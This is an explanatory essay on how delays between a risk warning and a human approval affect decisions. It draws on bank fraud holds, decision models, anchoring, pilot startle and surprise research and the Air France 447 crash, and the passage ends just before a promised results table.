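# Delays between flagging a risk and approving an action

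## What does it mean to separate a warning from the decision?

Many organisations control risky actions in two steps. First something raises a warning, and then a person decides whether the action goes ahead. Some also add a delay between the steps, hoping that the person will decide less hastily and get more cases right.

Suppose a customer of a British bank orders a payment of £40,000 to an account she has never paid before. She says it is the deposit on a flat. The bank's software compares the payment with her earlier ones, finds nothing like it and marks it as possible fraud. An employee must then release or refuse it. If the payment is genuine and the employee refuses it, the customer may lose the flat. If a fraudster posing as her solicitor sent her the account number and the employee releases the payment, the money is probably gone.

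The software's mark is a *flag*, a signal from a person or a machine that an action or situation may be risky. The employee is the *approver*, who must allow or refuse the action. A *gap* is time that somebody deliberately puts between the flag and the moment when the approver may decide or the decision takes effect. An hour's wait because the fraud team is short-staffed is not a gap, though it may have some of the same effects. A decision is *reflexive* when the approver makes it at once, from habit, alarm or deference, without weighing the particular case.

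UK law has allowed a gap between warning and decision since 30 October 2024. HM Treasury's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) let a bank delay a payment when it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. The bank must establish those grounds by the end of the next business day. It may then delay the payment only as long as it needs to contact the payer or other relevant parties, and no later than the end of the fourth business day after it received the order. It must also tell the payer about the delay, the reasons for it and anything it needs from them.

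A flag alone does not meet that test. The Financial Conduct Authority points out in its *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) that an unusual payment is not necessarily suspicious and is at first only a basis for further enquiry. During the delay, the money stays in the customer's account and earns interest, but she cannot spend it. The delay is a *holding action*, a reversible step that limits harm while the decision is pending. The bank must pay once its enquiries settle the doubt in the customer's favour, and it may not wait out the four days as a matter of policy. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Give Banks Time to Investigate Suspicious Checks* (2026) describes a similar American proposal, a bill from Representative Young Kim that would allow extended holds on suspicious checks and wire transfers.

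The fall in UK payment scams since 2023 is not evidence that the British hold works. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) examined authorised push payment scams, in which a criminal deceives the victim into ordering the payment. The monthly value of these scams over Faster Payments, the UK's near-instant payment system, was about 21% lower after October 2024 than in 2023. But the evaluation identifies a rule obliging banks to reimburse victims, which also took effect in October 2024, as a key driver of the fall. A Frontier Economics presentation lists the delay legislation among the policies outside the study's scope.

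### The habitual yes and the alarmed no

A gap is supposed to prevent reflexive decisions, and the employee at the bank can make two quite different ones.

An employee who reviews flagged payments may release one without looking at it closely. The Financial Conduct Authority notes that even customers with steady habits sometimes make unusual payments. Many other customers have erratic accounts for good reasons. After opening several hundred flags and finding a solicitor or a car dealer behind nearly all of them, the employee learns to press the release button. This is *habitual approval*, a reflexive yes that develops after many harmless requests. It raises the *miss rate*, the share of truly harmful cases that the approver lets through. People who supervise AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, can face a similar stream of requests.

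The employee may also refuse the flagged payment at once, perhaps because a colleague let a large fraud through last week or because the flag fills the screen in red. She may then refuse a legitimate payment, an error that the miss rate doesn't count. A bank that measured only missed frauds would therefore give its best rating to the employee who was most afraid of approving payments.

Time alone could plausibly reduce alarm. Elster argues in *Explaining Social Behavior* (2007) that emotions tend to fade quickly, so any obstacle to acting on them immediately could help. He adds that people rarely impose such delays on themselves, which is some reason for an institution to do it for them.

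Habit doesn't obviously fade with time in this way. After two hours the employee returns to the same screen, having already seen several hundred harmless cases, and the wait has given her no reason to treat this one differently. She may need an interruption that makes her do something. Designers call this a *forcing function*, a feature that makes a person think or act before accepting a recommendation. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, with examples such as checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and a rule that a doctor must consider an alternative hypothesis before accepting a diagnosis. At the bank, the release button might stay locked until the employee has telephoned the solicitor on a number from a public register.

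The content of the interruption matters too. Having to list reasons why the payment could be fraudulent might make an employee who approves from habit think more carefully, but it might alarm a frightened one further. Calming frightened employees should lead to more payments being released, while making habitual approvers think should lead to more refusals. If a bank introduced a gap and looked only at its overall refusal rate, these effects could cancel out and the gap would seem to have had no effect.

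### Fast and deliberate thinking

Both reflexes rest on the contrast between fast thinking, which is effortless, and deliberate thinking, which takes effort and attention. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman made the pair famous as System 1 and System 2, but in remarks published by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences he called them "fictitious characters" and said they have no distinct location in the brain. Some researchers doubt that there are two kinds of thinking at all. *Old Wine in a New Bottle* describes a brain-imaging study in which people judged emotional faces either intuitively or deliberately, and both approaches activated common networks. *Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes* reviews the proposal that the two differ only in degree, for instance in how much a task draws on working memory. A bank can use the terms without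 settling this dispute, most safely as descriptions of behaviour.

A quick decision can still be correct, however. In some experiments, people give a quick first answer and then get a chance to rethink it. *Single-Heuristic Reasoning* reports that the vast majority of the analytical answers people give after rethinking were already their first answers. An experienced fraud officer may likewise notice at a glance that an account number does not fit the story. Her decision is quick, but it is not reflexive in the sense used above, because she has taken in the details of the case. A gap gives an approver time to deliberate but cannot make her use it, and some approvers will have no mistake to correct.

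### Four places to put the time

An hour's gap can go in several places, and the approver spends it in a different position each time.

The bank can put the delay before the approver sees a recommendation. The employee gets the order and the customer's history first, while the software's advice to refuse stays hidden. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested a short version of this in an image task. Participants saw the message "AI is processing the image" for 30 seconds before the AI's suggestion and its explanation appeared. The hypothesis was that people would form their own answer while they waited and then check whether the explanation supported it. In another condition, participants had to submit an answer before seeing the suggestion and could change it afterward. This is stricter because it requires participants to form an answer, whereas they could wait 30 seconds without forming one.

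The delay can also come after the recommendation but before the decision. The employee has all the information, including the software's advice, but the buttons are disabled until two o'clock. She hasn't chosen yet, so she has no choice to defend.

When the delay falls *between approval and execution*, the employee approves the payment at ten and the money leaves at four. Until then, she or a colleague can withdraw the approval. The danger is that the decision has already been made and will stand unless somebody reopens it.

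Finally, the bank could pay immediately and allow a *right to cancel after execution*. Consumer law often does this. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) gives buyers three days to cancel certain sales made at their home or workplace, or at a seller's temporary location, such as a hotel room. The rule does not cover sales under $25 at the buyer's home or sales under $130 at temporary locations.

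*Paternalism and Deliberation* (Grossmann, 2025) describes an experiment that separates waiting to decide from being free to revise a decision. Players choose how many of 25 boxes to open. Each box holds $20, but one also hides a "curveball" that wipes out all the winnings. In one version, players learn the rules and must wait a day before choosing. In another, they choose immediately and may revise their choice the next day, when the boxes are opened. The experiment tested whether other people, who could cap the number of boxes, would set a looser cap for players with more time, and found that they did not. This result does not show which arrangement leads to better choices.

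Legal terms loosely follow the same distinction. A *waiting period* is a required delay before a person may make a choice or carry it out. A *cooling-off period* is a time after a choice in which the person can cancel it, typically a purchase or contract already concluded. Writers on gun laws sometimes use "cooling off" for the time a buyer must wait before taking the weapon home, but that is a waiting period. A right to cancel an action that has already taken effect is not a gap as defined above, but it belongs in the comparison because people often cite it as evidence about delay.

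The same delay can come before one person's decision and after another's. When the British bank holds the £40,000, its employee has not yet decided, so for her the delay comes before the decision. The customer decided when she placed the order, so for her it falls between decision and execution. The minister who announced the British rules was concerned with the customer. In a statement that EMM Legal quotes, he said that the extra time would help banks reach victims and "break the fraudster's spell before money is sent". A hold could do that without changing the employee's judgement.

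### Why the results do not add up to one answer

Imas, Kuhn and Mironova (2016), in *Waiting to Choose*, show how much the placement of a delay can matter. They recruited online workers to divide a set of tasks between two one-hour work periods, where putting tasks off usually meant doing more of them in total. Some workers chose as soon as they had read the terms. Others read the terms, waited an hour and then chose, and they assigned 17% more tasks to the earlier period than those who chose at once. When the hour's wait came before workers had seen the terms, the difference from choosing at once was 3%, well within chance. Another group chose at once but for work periods that began later, which produced only 40% of the effect of waiting after reading the terms.

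The workers were scheduling their own chores and nobody had warned them of a danger, so we can infer little about a bank employee from the percentages. But in the experiment, time helped when people knew what they were choosing and had not yet chosen, which is good reason not to assume that an hour's delay has the same effect whenever it comes.

Rights to cancel differ again, because they require a person to undo something. Harrison reports in *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work* that customers who were offered a cooling-off period did not change their minds, even when they would have considered the alternative better. Around 30% responded only when the seller contacted them to ask whether they still wanted to opt in. In most cancellation schemes, the sale stands if the customer does nothing, whereas a held payment can stay where it is until somebody acts. Harrison's result is therefore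 poor evidence about what a hold would do, and a successful hold would be equally poor evidence for cancellation rights.

A legal waiting period usually applies to everyone who wants to do a certain thing, and Grossmann observes that it applies equally to people who have already thought the matter through. A delay that follows a flag affects only the flagged cases, so its value depends partly on how good the flags are. That hardly matters for a law that makes every buyer wait. Averaging results from studies of the two kinds of delay would therefore not give a usable estimate for either kind.

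### Why irreversible actions attract gaps

Grossmann lists gun purchases, abortion, sterilisation, marriage, divorce and adoption as decisions on which governments have imposed waiting periods. Most of these decisions are hard or impossible to reverse. A right to cancel may be enough for a vacuum cleaner bought on the doorstep, since the buyer can return it and get her money back. It would help very little after a sterilisation, so any time for reflection has to come before the procedure.

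The £40,000 payment is hard to reverse, which makes it more like the operation than the vacuum cleaner. Faster Payments moves money in near real time, and criminals then pass the stolen funds through a chain of "mule" accounts. Frontier Economics estimates that banks and other payment firms now reimburse 65% of scam losses by value, but reimbursement doesn't reverse the payment and mostly shifts the cost from the victim to the firms. The bank can still release a payment it has held, whereas releasing it removes the option to hold it. When the approver is unsure and may soon learn more, that is a strong reason to hold the payment for a while.

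The argument also depends on the wait being reversible, which it sometimes isn't. If the seller of the flat has another buyer ready, a hold of four business days may end the purchase just as a refusal would. The bank would owe the customer for any interest and charges the delay caused, but not for wider losses. The Financial Conduct Authority gives a missed investment as an example of such a loss.

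## Why might waiting change a decision?

At least five things could make an approver decide better after a wait. She may weigh more of the evidence, or her alarm may fade. She may form her own view before a recommendation influences her. New facts may come in, and other people may use the time to object. These mechanisms require different conditions, so a bank that adds an hour's gap should know which ones it is relying on.

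### Weighing more of the evidence

The *drift-diffusion model*, which psychologists use for quick choices between two options, gives the most exact account of why time might improve a judgement. Suppose the employee is reading the file on the £40,000 payment. Most details point towards the truth, but some mislead her. The model represents her state of mind as a running total of evidence that starts at zero. On average the total moves towards the correct answer at a rate v, the *drift*, while random *noise* of size s pushes it up or down. She gives the right answer if the total reaches +a and the wrong one if it reaches −a. The distance a, called the *bound*, represents how much evidence she wants before she decides.

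Bogacz, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, give formulas for how often such a decision-maker is right and how long she takes. In the notation above they are:

share correct = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av/s²))

mean decision time = (a/v) × tanh(av/s²)

Here tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1. The table sets s = 1, measures time in seconds, and compares a drift of 0.5 with a drift of zero. A drift of zero means that nothing the employee is looking at distinguishes fraud from honest payments.

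| Bound a | Correct, v = 0.5 | Mean time, v = 0.5 | Correct, v = 0 | Mean time, v = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.9 s | 50% | 1 s |
| 2 | 88% | 3.0 s | 50% | 4 s |
| 3 | 95% | 5.4 s | 50% | 9 s |

When a file is informative, raising the bound (the amount of evidence required before deciding) improves accuracy, but by less each time. Raising it from 1 to 2 takes about two more seconds and improves accuracy by 15 percentage points. Raising it from 2 to 3 takes slightly longer than that and adds 7 points.

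The zero-drift columns use a limit that Srivastava, Holmes and Simen (2016) derive in *Explicit moments of decision times for single- and double-threshold drift-diffusion processes*. In that limit, half the decisions are wrong whatever the bound, and the mean time is a²/s². More time normally helps because random errors in reading the evidence tend to cancel out. If the evidence contains no signal, the employee takes nine times as long and is still right only half the time.

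*A comparative study of drift diffusion and linear ballistic accumulator models* (Goldfarb, Leonard and colleagues, 2014) considers people who earn rewards for correct answers within a fixed period. When the evidence is pure noise, their best strategy is to guess at once and move on to the next trial. A bank can't reasonably tell its staff to guess, but by the same reasoning, an employee shouldn't keep rereading an uninformative file and would do better to look for information the file doesn't contain.

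In the table, the person deciding stops when she has seen enough, whereas a gap sets the time for her. Bogacz and colleagues treat this second case separately, and in it accuracy depends on the square root of the time allowed. With a drift of 0.5, someone who must answer after exactly three seconds is right about 81% of the time, compared with 88% for someone who averages three seconds but chooses when to stop. Choosing helps because she can finish early when the evidence is clear and continue when it is mixed. If the gap sets only a minimum time, she can still continue after it ends.

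Having to wait doesn't mean that a person keeps weighing the evidence. Kiani, Hanks and Shadlen (2008), in *Bounded Integration in Parietal Cortex Underlies Decisions*, trained two rhesus monkeys to judge which way a cloud of dots was moving. The dots stayed on the screen for varying times, up to a second and a half, and the monkeys could not answer until they disappeared. For about 0.4 seconds, the monkeys' performance improved as fast as perfect accumulation of evidence would allow. After that it improved more slowly. In a further test with one monkey, the researchers nudged the motion in one direction for a fifth of a second. When the viewing time was long, a late nudge swayed the choice less than an early one. The monkeys had apparently made up their minds before they were allowed to answer, and an employee who has to wait before approving an action may do the same.

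Other versions of the model also limit how much extra time can help. *The Effects of Evidence Bounds on Decision-Making* (Zhang, 2012) reviews one in which accuracy levels off however long the decision-maker has. With some settings, early evidence dominates and later evidence hardly affects the decision. Zhang adds that researchers do not fully understand whether people give more weight to early or late evidence.

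These models were built for decisions that take seconds. *Age differences in diffusion model parameters* lists fast responses among the model's central assumptions, and *Decision-making through evidence integration at long timescales* (Waskom and Kiani, 2018) notes that most research on evidence integration has used simple tasks with little time to deliberate. The percentages therefore don't predict what would happen at a bank, but people given a longer wait would probably still need informative evidence to examine.

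### Letting alarm fade

The economist George Loewenstein distinguishes *hot* states, such as fear, anger or craving, from *cold* states, in which a person has no such feelings. People are bad at predicting what they would want in the other state. In a hot state they overestimate how stable their current preferences are, and in a cold state they underestimate how much strong feeling would change what they want. In the Social Science Space interview *George Loewenstein on Hot and Cold Affect* (2022), he says that people don't learn to correct for this, however often their feelings rise and fall.

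An alarmed employee will tend to believe that waiting an hour would not change her view. This may be part of why, as Elster observed, people seldom impose such delays on themselves.

Loewenstein, though, thinks people make their worst mistakes in the cold state, because they cannot imagine how they would behave when hot. They misjudge others in the same way. Once the employee has calmed down, she may find it hard to believe that a stranger on the telephone frightened a sensible customer into moving £40,000, and she might release the payment for that reason. People who design waiting periods are usually calm too. In Grossmann's experiment with the 25 boxes, the people setting the rules expected a day's wait to bring players only slightly closer to the choice they themselves considered ideal. If Loewenstein is right, such forecasts deserve some suspicion, at least when the decision stirs up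 strong feelings.

It is also unclear how long the wait would have to be. *What is an Emotion?*, a chapter in a university textbook, describes emotions as short-lived and treats a return to normal within ten minutes as the accurate answer. But half of its participants said that an emotion they recalled had lasted more than an hour. When asked to draw its course, 69% showed it taking at least an hour to fade, and in some cases more than a week. The chapter describes these answers as misperceptions. They may be, but people can also set an emotion off again by going over the event. An employee who spends the wait thinking about last week's fraud may be no calmer at the end of it.

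The bank should want the wait to remove an employee's panic but not her anticipation of regret. *The Hedgefox*, the introduction to a book on emotion and decisions, summarises a chapter by Roy Baumeister, Nathan DeWall and Liqing Zhang that separates current emotions from anticipated ones. Current emotions often lead people to consider information hastily or incompletely, while anticipating how an outcome will feel often helps them set priorities. An employee who imagines the regret she would feel tomorrow if the money had gone has a good reason to ring the solicitor today.

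If a delay works by letting alarm fade, it should reduce panicked refusals even when the employee spends the time on something unrelated. It should do little about habitual approvals, which are fast but already calm. People often confuse the distinction between fast and slow decisions with the one between emotional and calm decisions, and so treat every fast decision as an emotional one.

### Forming a view before hearing the advice

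People's judgements tend to stay close to the first figure or opinion they encounter, which psychologists call *anchoring*. The drift-diffusion model can roughly represent this. *Semantic influences on object detection* describes the starting value of the model's running total as the decision-maker's initial bias towards one option. So if the bank's software gives the employee a recommendation before she opens the file, her total may start closer to one of the bounds.

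Time spent on an informative file can reduce the effect of a wrong recommendation. Suppose that a wrong recommendation moves the employee's starting point from 0 to −0.5, with v = 0.5 and s = 1 as before. Srivastava and colleagues' formula for biased starts then gives 46%, 79% and 92% correct for bounds of 1, 2 and 3, compared with 73%, 88% and 95% without the recommendation. An employee who decides on little evidence is therefore right less often than chance, while one who requires a lot of evidence loses only about three percentage points of accuracy.

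If the file is uninformative, waiting helps much less. With zero drift and a bound of 1, the employee follows the bad recommendation 75% of the time. Tripling the bound lowers that to 58%, even though she learns nothing about the payment.

An anchor could also change how the employee interprets the evidence, which is worse than shifting her starting point. After reading "probably genuine", she may take the customer's hurry as a sign of an anxious homebuyer rather than a warning. The drift then points the wrong way. At v = −0.5, the same bounds give 27%, 12% and 5% correct, so the more carefully she reads, the more likely she is to be wrong. A gap after the recommendation would make a wrong decision even more likely.

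A gap before the recommendation avoids both problems if the employee uses it to reach a view. But when the advice is good, hiding it deprives her of useful help. In the model, a correct recommendation that shifts the start by the same amount raises accuracy at a bound of 1 from 73% to 90%. And once she has committed to her own view, she may hold on to it against better advice.

### New information before an irreversible step

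In everything discussed so far, the evidence stays the same while the employee changes. During a real hold, new evidence may also arrive, for example if the solicitor rings back.

An example with invented figures shows what waiting can be worth. Suppose one in ten payments like this one is fraudulent. Releasing a fraudulent payment loses £40,000, and refusing a genuine one costs the customer £6,000 in wasted fees and a new search for a flat. If the employee has to decide today, the expected loss is £4,000 from releasing the payment and £5,400 from refusing it, so she should release it.

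Now suppose she can wait until tomorrow at a cost of £300, and by then the solicitor will have confirmed or denied the account number. She will release the payment if it is genuine and refuse it if it isn't, so she loses only the £300. Waiting saves £3,700 compared with the better of today's two choices. Her sum for today was correct, but it left out the option of deciding later, so acting on it would have been a mistake.

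Economists call this kind of advantage *option value*. It exists because the payment is irreversible. If the bank could recall the money tomorrow at no cost, the employee would have no reason to wait. She could release it now, hear from the solicitor and recall it if necessary.

The benefit of waiting also depends on getting an answer. If there is an even chance that nobody at the solicitor's office answers the phone, the expected loss from waiting rises to £2,300, which is still better than deciding today. If nobody calls the office, the employee faces the same choice tomorrow and has spent £300 on the delay, for an expected loss of £4,300. The answer must also be reliable. Calling the number in the customer's latest email could connect the employee to the fraudster, who would confirm the account.

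Unlike the other mechanisms, this one would help even an approver who is calm, unbiased and very good at reading files, because she would still gain from the solicitor's answer. How long the delay needs to be depends on how quickly the facts can arrive, so an hour may be enough on a Tuesday morning but not on a Saturday night.

### Other people get the time too

Grossmann opens his paper with Fontenelle's story about the philosopher Leibniz, who at fifty thought of marrying. The woman asked for time to reflect, which gave Leibniz time to reflect as well, and he never married.

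When a bank holds a flagged payment for an hour before an employee can approve it, other people also have time to notice a problem. A colleague might recognise the account number from another case, or the customer might mention the payment to her daughter, who asks why the solicitor changed banks. These people have a clear advantage over the employee because they haven't just looked at several hundred harmless payments. They could stop a bad payment even if the delay wouldn't have changed the employee's decision.

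Waiting gives other people a chance to object only if they know the decision is pending and somebody can act on what they say. A hold that only the employee can see doesn't give them that chance. But an employee who expects a colleague to catch mistakes may check less carefully, and a fraudster who learns of the hold can use the time to coach the customer on what to tell the bank.

Outside advice makes results harder to interpret. If a bank introduces a delay and losses fall, the approvers may be judging better, or they may be judging as before while customers' relatives step in. Experiments can separate these explanations by preventing participants from communicating. Imas and colleagues did this when they repeated their scheduling task in a laboratory, and waiting had about as large an effect as it had online. The effect evidently did not require outside advice there, although advice could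 still add to it elsewhere.

### When the first answer is already right

Slower decisions are not necessarily better. In the rethinking experiments mentioned earlier, most of the analytical answers were people's first answers. Some psychologists therefore speak of *logical intuitions*, quick responses that already reflect the relevant rule. If a person's first answer is right, more time may only help her explain it.

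The drift-diffusion model supports the same point about expertise. Suppose an experienced fraud officer takes in evidence four times as fast as the employee, with v = 2. With a bound of only 1, she is right 98% of the time and needs about half a second, so an imposed wait could improve her accuracy very little. The model also produces both hasty and careful decisions from a single process, depending on the bound and the quality of the evidence, without a separate slow system to correct a fast one. A difference in speed is therefore weak evidence for two kinds of thinking. The model doesn't refute the two-system account, though, because it comes from much simpler tasks than judging a payment.

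A laboratory experiment by Imas and colleagues gives another reason to doubt that waiting makes people think more carefully in general. After the wait, participants were given puzzles designed to have tempting wrong answers. Those who had waited did no better than those who had not. They hadn't seen the puzzles beforehand, so they could not have thought about them while waiting. The wait seems to have led people to think about the particular choice they knew was coming.

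Quick choices can be better on average than slow ones. Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling*, work out when this pattern appears, treating the option a person chooses most often as the accurate one. As Grossmann notes, decision times in their model depend on the decision-maker and the problem and are not set from outside. People take longer over hard cases and get more of them wrong, so an employee's slowest decisions may be her worst simply because those cases were hard. Forcing her to decide quickly would not make the cases easier, so the pattern does not show that hurrying people improves their choices.

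A bank may still learn something useful from the timing of mistakes. Bogacz and colleagues explain that errors tend to take longer than correct answers when some cases are harder than others. Errors tend to be faster when the starting point varies from case to case, because many of them begin close to the wrong bound. So if an employee's wrong decisions are mostly her quick ones, the bank has some reason to suspect habit or alarm, and a delay might help. If they are mostly her slow ones, she probably lacks information, and she won't get it from more time with the same file. Both patterns can occur in the same employee, so timing alone can't establish the cause of her mistakes.

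People can also use the extra time to defend a first impression. The employee who has told a colleague that a payment "looks fine" now has a reason to look for facts that support that view. Similarly, in one version of the model in Zhang's review, later evidence has little effect on the choice once the total has moved far enough to one side. After an hour of looking for such facts, the employee's decision would be the same, her confidence would probably be higher, and an observer might easily mistake the hour for careful deliberation.

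### What an empty hour can do

If the bank locks the release button for an hour, closes the file and gives the employee nothing else to do, her alarm may fade, unless she spends the hour dwelling on what alarmed her. She may also think over what she remembers of the case, which could help if she had read the file properly and had not yet made up her mind. An employee who approves from habit will remember little of the case and has no particular reason to think it over.

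The remaining mechanisms work only if the bank arranges for them. The employee needs an informative file to weigh more evidence. She needs the recommendation to stay hidden to form an independent view, and probably also a box where she must enter her own answer. New information usually arrives because somebody has asked for it. Colleagues and relatives can object only if they hear about the payment in time.

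An hour spent only waiting is therefore more likely to stop an employee from refusing a payment out of fear than from approving one carelessly. A bank that mainly wants to catch more fraud should expect little benefit from the wait's effect on the employee. The wait might do more for the customer, who may have ordered the payment in a state of strong emotion.

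## How do people react when an automated system surprises them?

A bank can take its time reviewing a held payment because the money stays in the account. But an aircraft keeps moving while its pilots work out what has gone wrong, and what they do in the first few seconds can make the problem worse. A bank's hold provides both more time and a situation that stays still, and research on surprised pilots helps to separate the two.

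### "What is it doing now?"

An *automation surprise* happens when an operator discovers that an automated system is doing something they did not expect or cannot explain. In a 1997 handbook chapter, Sarter, Woods and Billings traced these surprises to miscommunication between people and machines. For instance, a crew may believe the autopilot is holding one course when it is following another, and not notice until the aircraft turns.

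*Models of Automation Surprise* (De Boer and Dekker, 2017) lists three conditions that typically underlie automation surprises. The system acts without an immediately preceding command, its users have an incomplete idea of how it works, and it gives them little information about what it is doing or will do next. One pilot in the survey said that if a crew programs a new approach while already flying one, the aircraft may head back to the point where the approach begins. The pilot knew why this happens but was still surprised for a fraction of a second.

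In *Automation surprise*, De Boer and Hurts report on a survey of 200 Dutch airline pilots, who described the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?" De Boer and Hurts estimate that this happens to each pilot about three times a year. In 90% of the cases pilots described, the aircraft did not get into a state that the crew wanted to avoid, and only one pilot reported damage.

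De Boer and Dekker used the answers to compare two explanations. According to Parasuraman and Manzey, people trust the machine too much and stop checking it. According to Rankin, Woltjer and Field, people fit what they see into their existing picture of the situation until the mismatch becomes too large to ignore. The difference matters when adding a delay, because someone who has stopped checking needs a reason to look again, while someone with the wrong picture needs more information about what the machine is doing.

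De Boer and Dekker favour the second explanation. Of the pilots who described a surprise, 59% had lost no trust in the automation, and 89% of those who answered the question had noticed the problem without help from an alarm or a colleague. But pilots can't report surprises they never noticed, and complacent pilots would miss more of them.

The figures on causes are also less clear than they look. Pilots blamed a system malfunction in 63% of the events, which De Boer and Dekker interpret as misunderstanding by the pilots, since aircraft systems rarely fail. Pilots cited excessive trust or complacency 38 times. The paper reports this as 12%, apparently of all 315 reasons the pilots listed, but it is 21% of the 180 events, which must be the basis of the 63%. The survey therefore gives the second explanation some support but doesn't rule out the first.

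### Startle and surprise

A delay should affect *startle* and *surprise* differently, though people often use the words interchangeably. Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026), in *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, describe startle as an emotional and bodily response to something sudden and intense that might be a threat. It begins with a reflex, typically within a tenth of a second, that makes people blink and raise their shoulders. If the threat persists, their heart rate and breathing speed up. Surprise is a person's response to an event that doesn't fit her expectations and that she can't immediately explain.

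Startle and surprise can each occur without much of the other. Chen and colleagues designed a simulator scenario in which lightning struck with a bright flash and loud thunder after a forecast of thunderstorms, which they expected to startle pilots without surprising them much. In another scenario, the main flight display went black, which was puzzling but not immediately threatening. Surprise seems to be more common in practice. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle, and surprise effects in the aviation context* cites an analysis of US incident reports from 1994 to 2013, in which 902 reports mentioned surprise and 134 mentioned startle.

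Landman (2019), in *Managing startle and surprise in the cockpit*, explains surprise using the idea of a *frame*, a person's stored knowledge of how a situation works, what to expect and what to do. A frame lets a pilot respond automatically, which saves effort as long as the frame fits the situation. When it no longer fits, the pilot has to adjust or replace it. Landman suggests that stress makes this harder by occupying working memory and drawing attention to whatever stands out in the surroundings.

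Some mental abilities can stay impaired for 17 to 60 seconds after a startling event, so a delay of a minute or two could be enough for them to recover. A misunderstanding of what is happening has no such time limit and can persist after the person has calmed down completely.

Chen and colleagues tried to measure how much startle and surprise each interfere with thinking. Twenty-six professional pilots flew eight scenarios while listening to spoken numbers and pressing a button to show whether each was odd or even. The more startled the pilots reported being, the more slowly they responded, but surprise had no significant association with their speed. The task may have missed the main effect of surprise, which is on how people explain events, because pilots can recognise an odd number without understanding what has happened to the aircraft.

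Landman's own experiments come closer to that effect. In one, 20 pilots took a refresher course on recovering from an *upset*, in which an aircraft gets into a dangerous orientation. They followed the procedure significantly less well when the upset came unexpectedly. The procedure required them to reduce the load on the wings before rolling level, but none of them waited to roll, even when they knew the upset was coming.

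In two other studies, Landman misled participants about how far the aircraft was banking. When they had to level it, some misread the instrument that shows the horizon and steered the wrong way. They reacted too quickly for feeling overwhelmed to be the cause, and some took considerable time to correct themselves. Landman, Groen and colleagues report in *Keep Calm and Reframe* that even a minor surprise can trigger reflexive responses instead of analytical ones.

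### Air France 447

BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), the French investigation into the loss of Air France flight 447, describes how startle and a mistaken understanding of the situation contributed to the crash. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at night with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed.

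One co-pilot immediately took over by hand. The aircraft was rolling to the right, so he moved the stick to the left, but he also pulled it back. This soon raised the nose to 11 degrees, and the aircraft climbed fast. BEA considers surprise a normal reaction for any crew. It attributes his excessive first movements to startle, made worse by a lack of practice flying by hand at high altitude and by controls that were responding unusually. The other co-pilot called out the loss of the speed readings at 2:10:16, then read through a series of computer messages, none of which identified the fault.

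A continuous stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose. The co-pilot kept raising it. The warning sounded for 54 seconds and neither man mentioned it. They may not have noticed it, since another alarm had sounded for 34 of the previous 46 seconds, or they may have heard it and dismissed it. In earlier incidents that the BEA studied, almost all the crews who heard a stall warning considered it surprising and irrelevant.

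BEA suggests that the co-pilot may have feared he was flying too fast. The computer had displayed a maximum speed but no minimum, and he could have taken the shaking of the stalling aircraft as a sign of excessive speed. If he believed this, raising the nose made sense, and he would have seen the stall warning as another faulty indication.

Meanwhile, the original fault had cleared: the left-hand speed display was wrong for only 29 seconds, and all three speed displays agreed again about a minute after the disconnection. By then the aircraft had lost much of its speed in the climb. It reached about 38,000 feet and began to fall. The captain returned at about 2:11:42, and the aircraft was soon descending at about 10,000 feet a minute. Around the same time, the speed readings became invalid and the stall warning stopped. When the co-pilot later lowered the nose, the readings returned and the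 warning started again, so a correct action appeared to bring back the alarm. Nobody identified the stall, and the aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, killing everyone on board.

The crew had four minutes and 23 seconds between the disconnection and the impact, but little of that time was usable. BEA notes that within the first minute the aircraft left the range of speeds and altitudes in which it could fly normally, and that each passing second required a more determined correction. After about 2:12, only an extremely purposeful crew that understood the situation well could perhaps have recovered control.

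Pilots are supposed to steady the aircraft first and look for the cause afterwards. On flight 447, the second co-pilot began looking for the cause while the aircraft was still climbing. He attended to the flight path for about twelve seconds and told his colleague to descend, and the nose came down somewhat. Then he went back to looking for the cause and began calling the captain.

Leaving the controls alone to gain time would have been unsafe. The aircraft rolled more than eight degrees in two seconds before anybody touched the stick, and its engines were producing less thrust than level flight required, so somebody had to make small corrections. The standard response to unreliable airspeed is to return to pitch and power settings that the crew knows to be safe. If the co-pilots had done that, the speed readings would probably have come back before the crew needed to know why the readings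 had been lost.

### Hands on the wheel

The co-pilot took manual control almost at once and never found out what the aircraft was doing. The driver of a partly automated car can be in a similar position when the car signals her to take over. How soon she touches the wheel or the brake is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to how long she needs to understand the traffic.

Suppose a driver grips the wheel two seconds after her automated car signals her to take over, but needs eight seconds to notice a lorry in the next lane. At 110 kilometres an hour, she travels about 180 metres in the six seconds between, able to steer but not knowing where it is safe to go. If she meets an obstacle then, she may swerve into the lorry. A test that timed only her hands would count this as a quick and successful takeover. An earlier signal would give her time to look around, if the car kept driving safely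 until she was ready.

### Teaching pilots to pause

After accidents such as Air France 447, aviation authorities recommended or required that pilots receive training in dealing with startle and surprise. One approach is to teach a short routine that interrupts the first reaction. Landman, van Middelaar and colleagues (2020), in *The Effectiveness of a Mnemonic-Type Startle and Surprise Management Procedure for Pilots*, tested a routine called COOL, which has four steps:

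- **Calm down:** take a deep breath, sit upright and relax the shoulders and hands.
- **Observe:** call out the basic instrument readings before trying to explain them.
- **Outline:** say what might be wrong or, failing that, how the aircraft is behaving.
- **Lead:** choose a plan and carry it out.

Twelve airline pilots learned the routine and twelve did not. Each then flew a simulated light aircraft alone through four emergencies: a wing flap that failed to extend, cargo that slid towards the tail, a false stall warning and a faulty airspeed indicator. The table shows the average share of the researchers' criteria that the pilots met.

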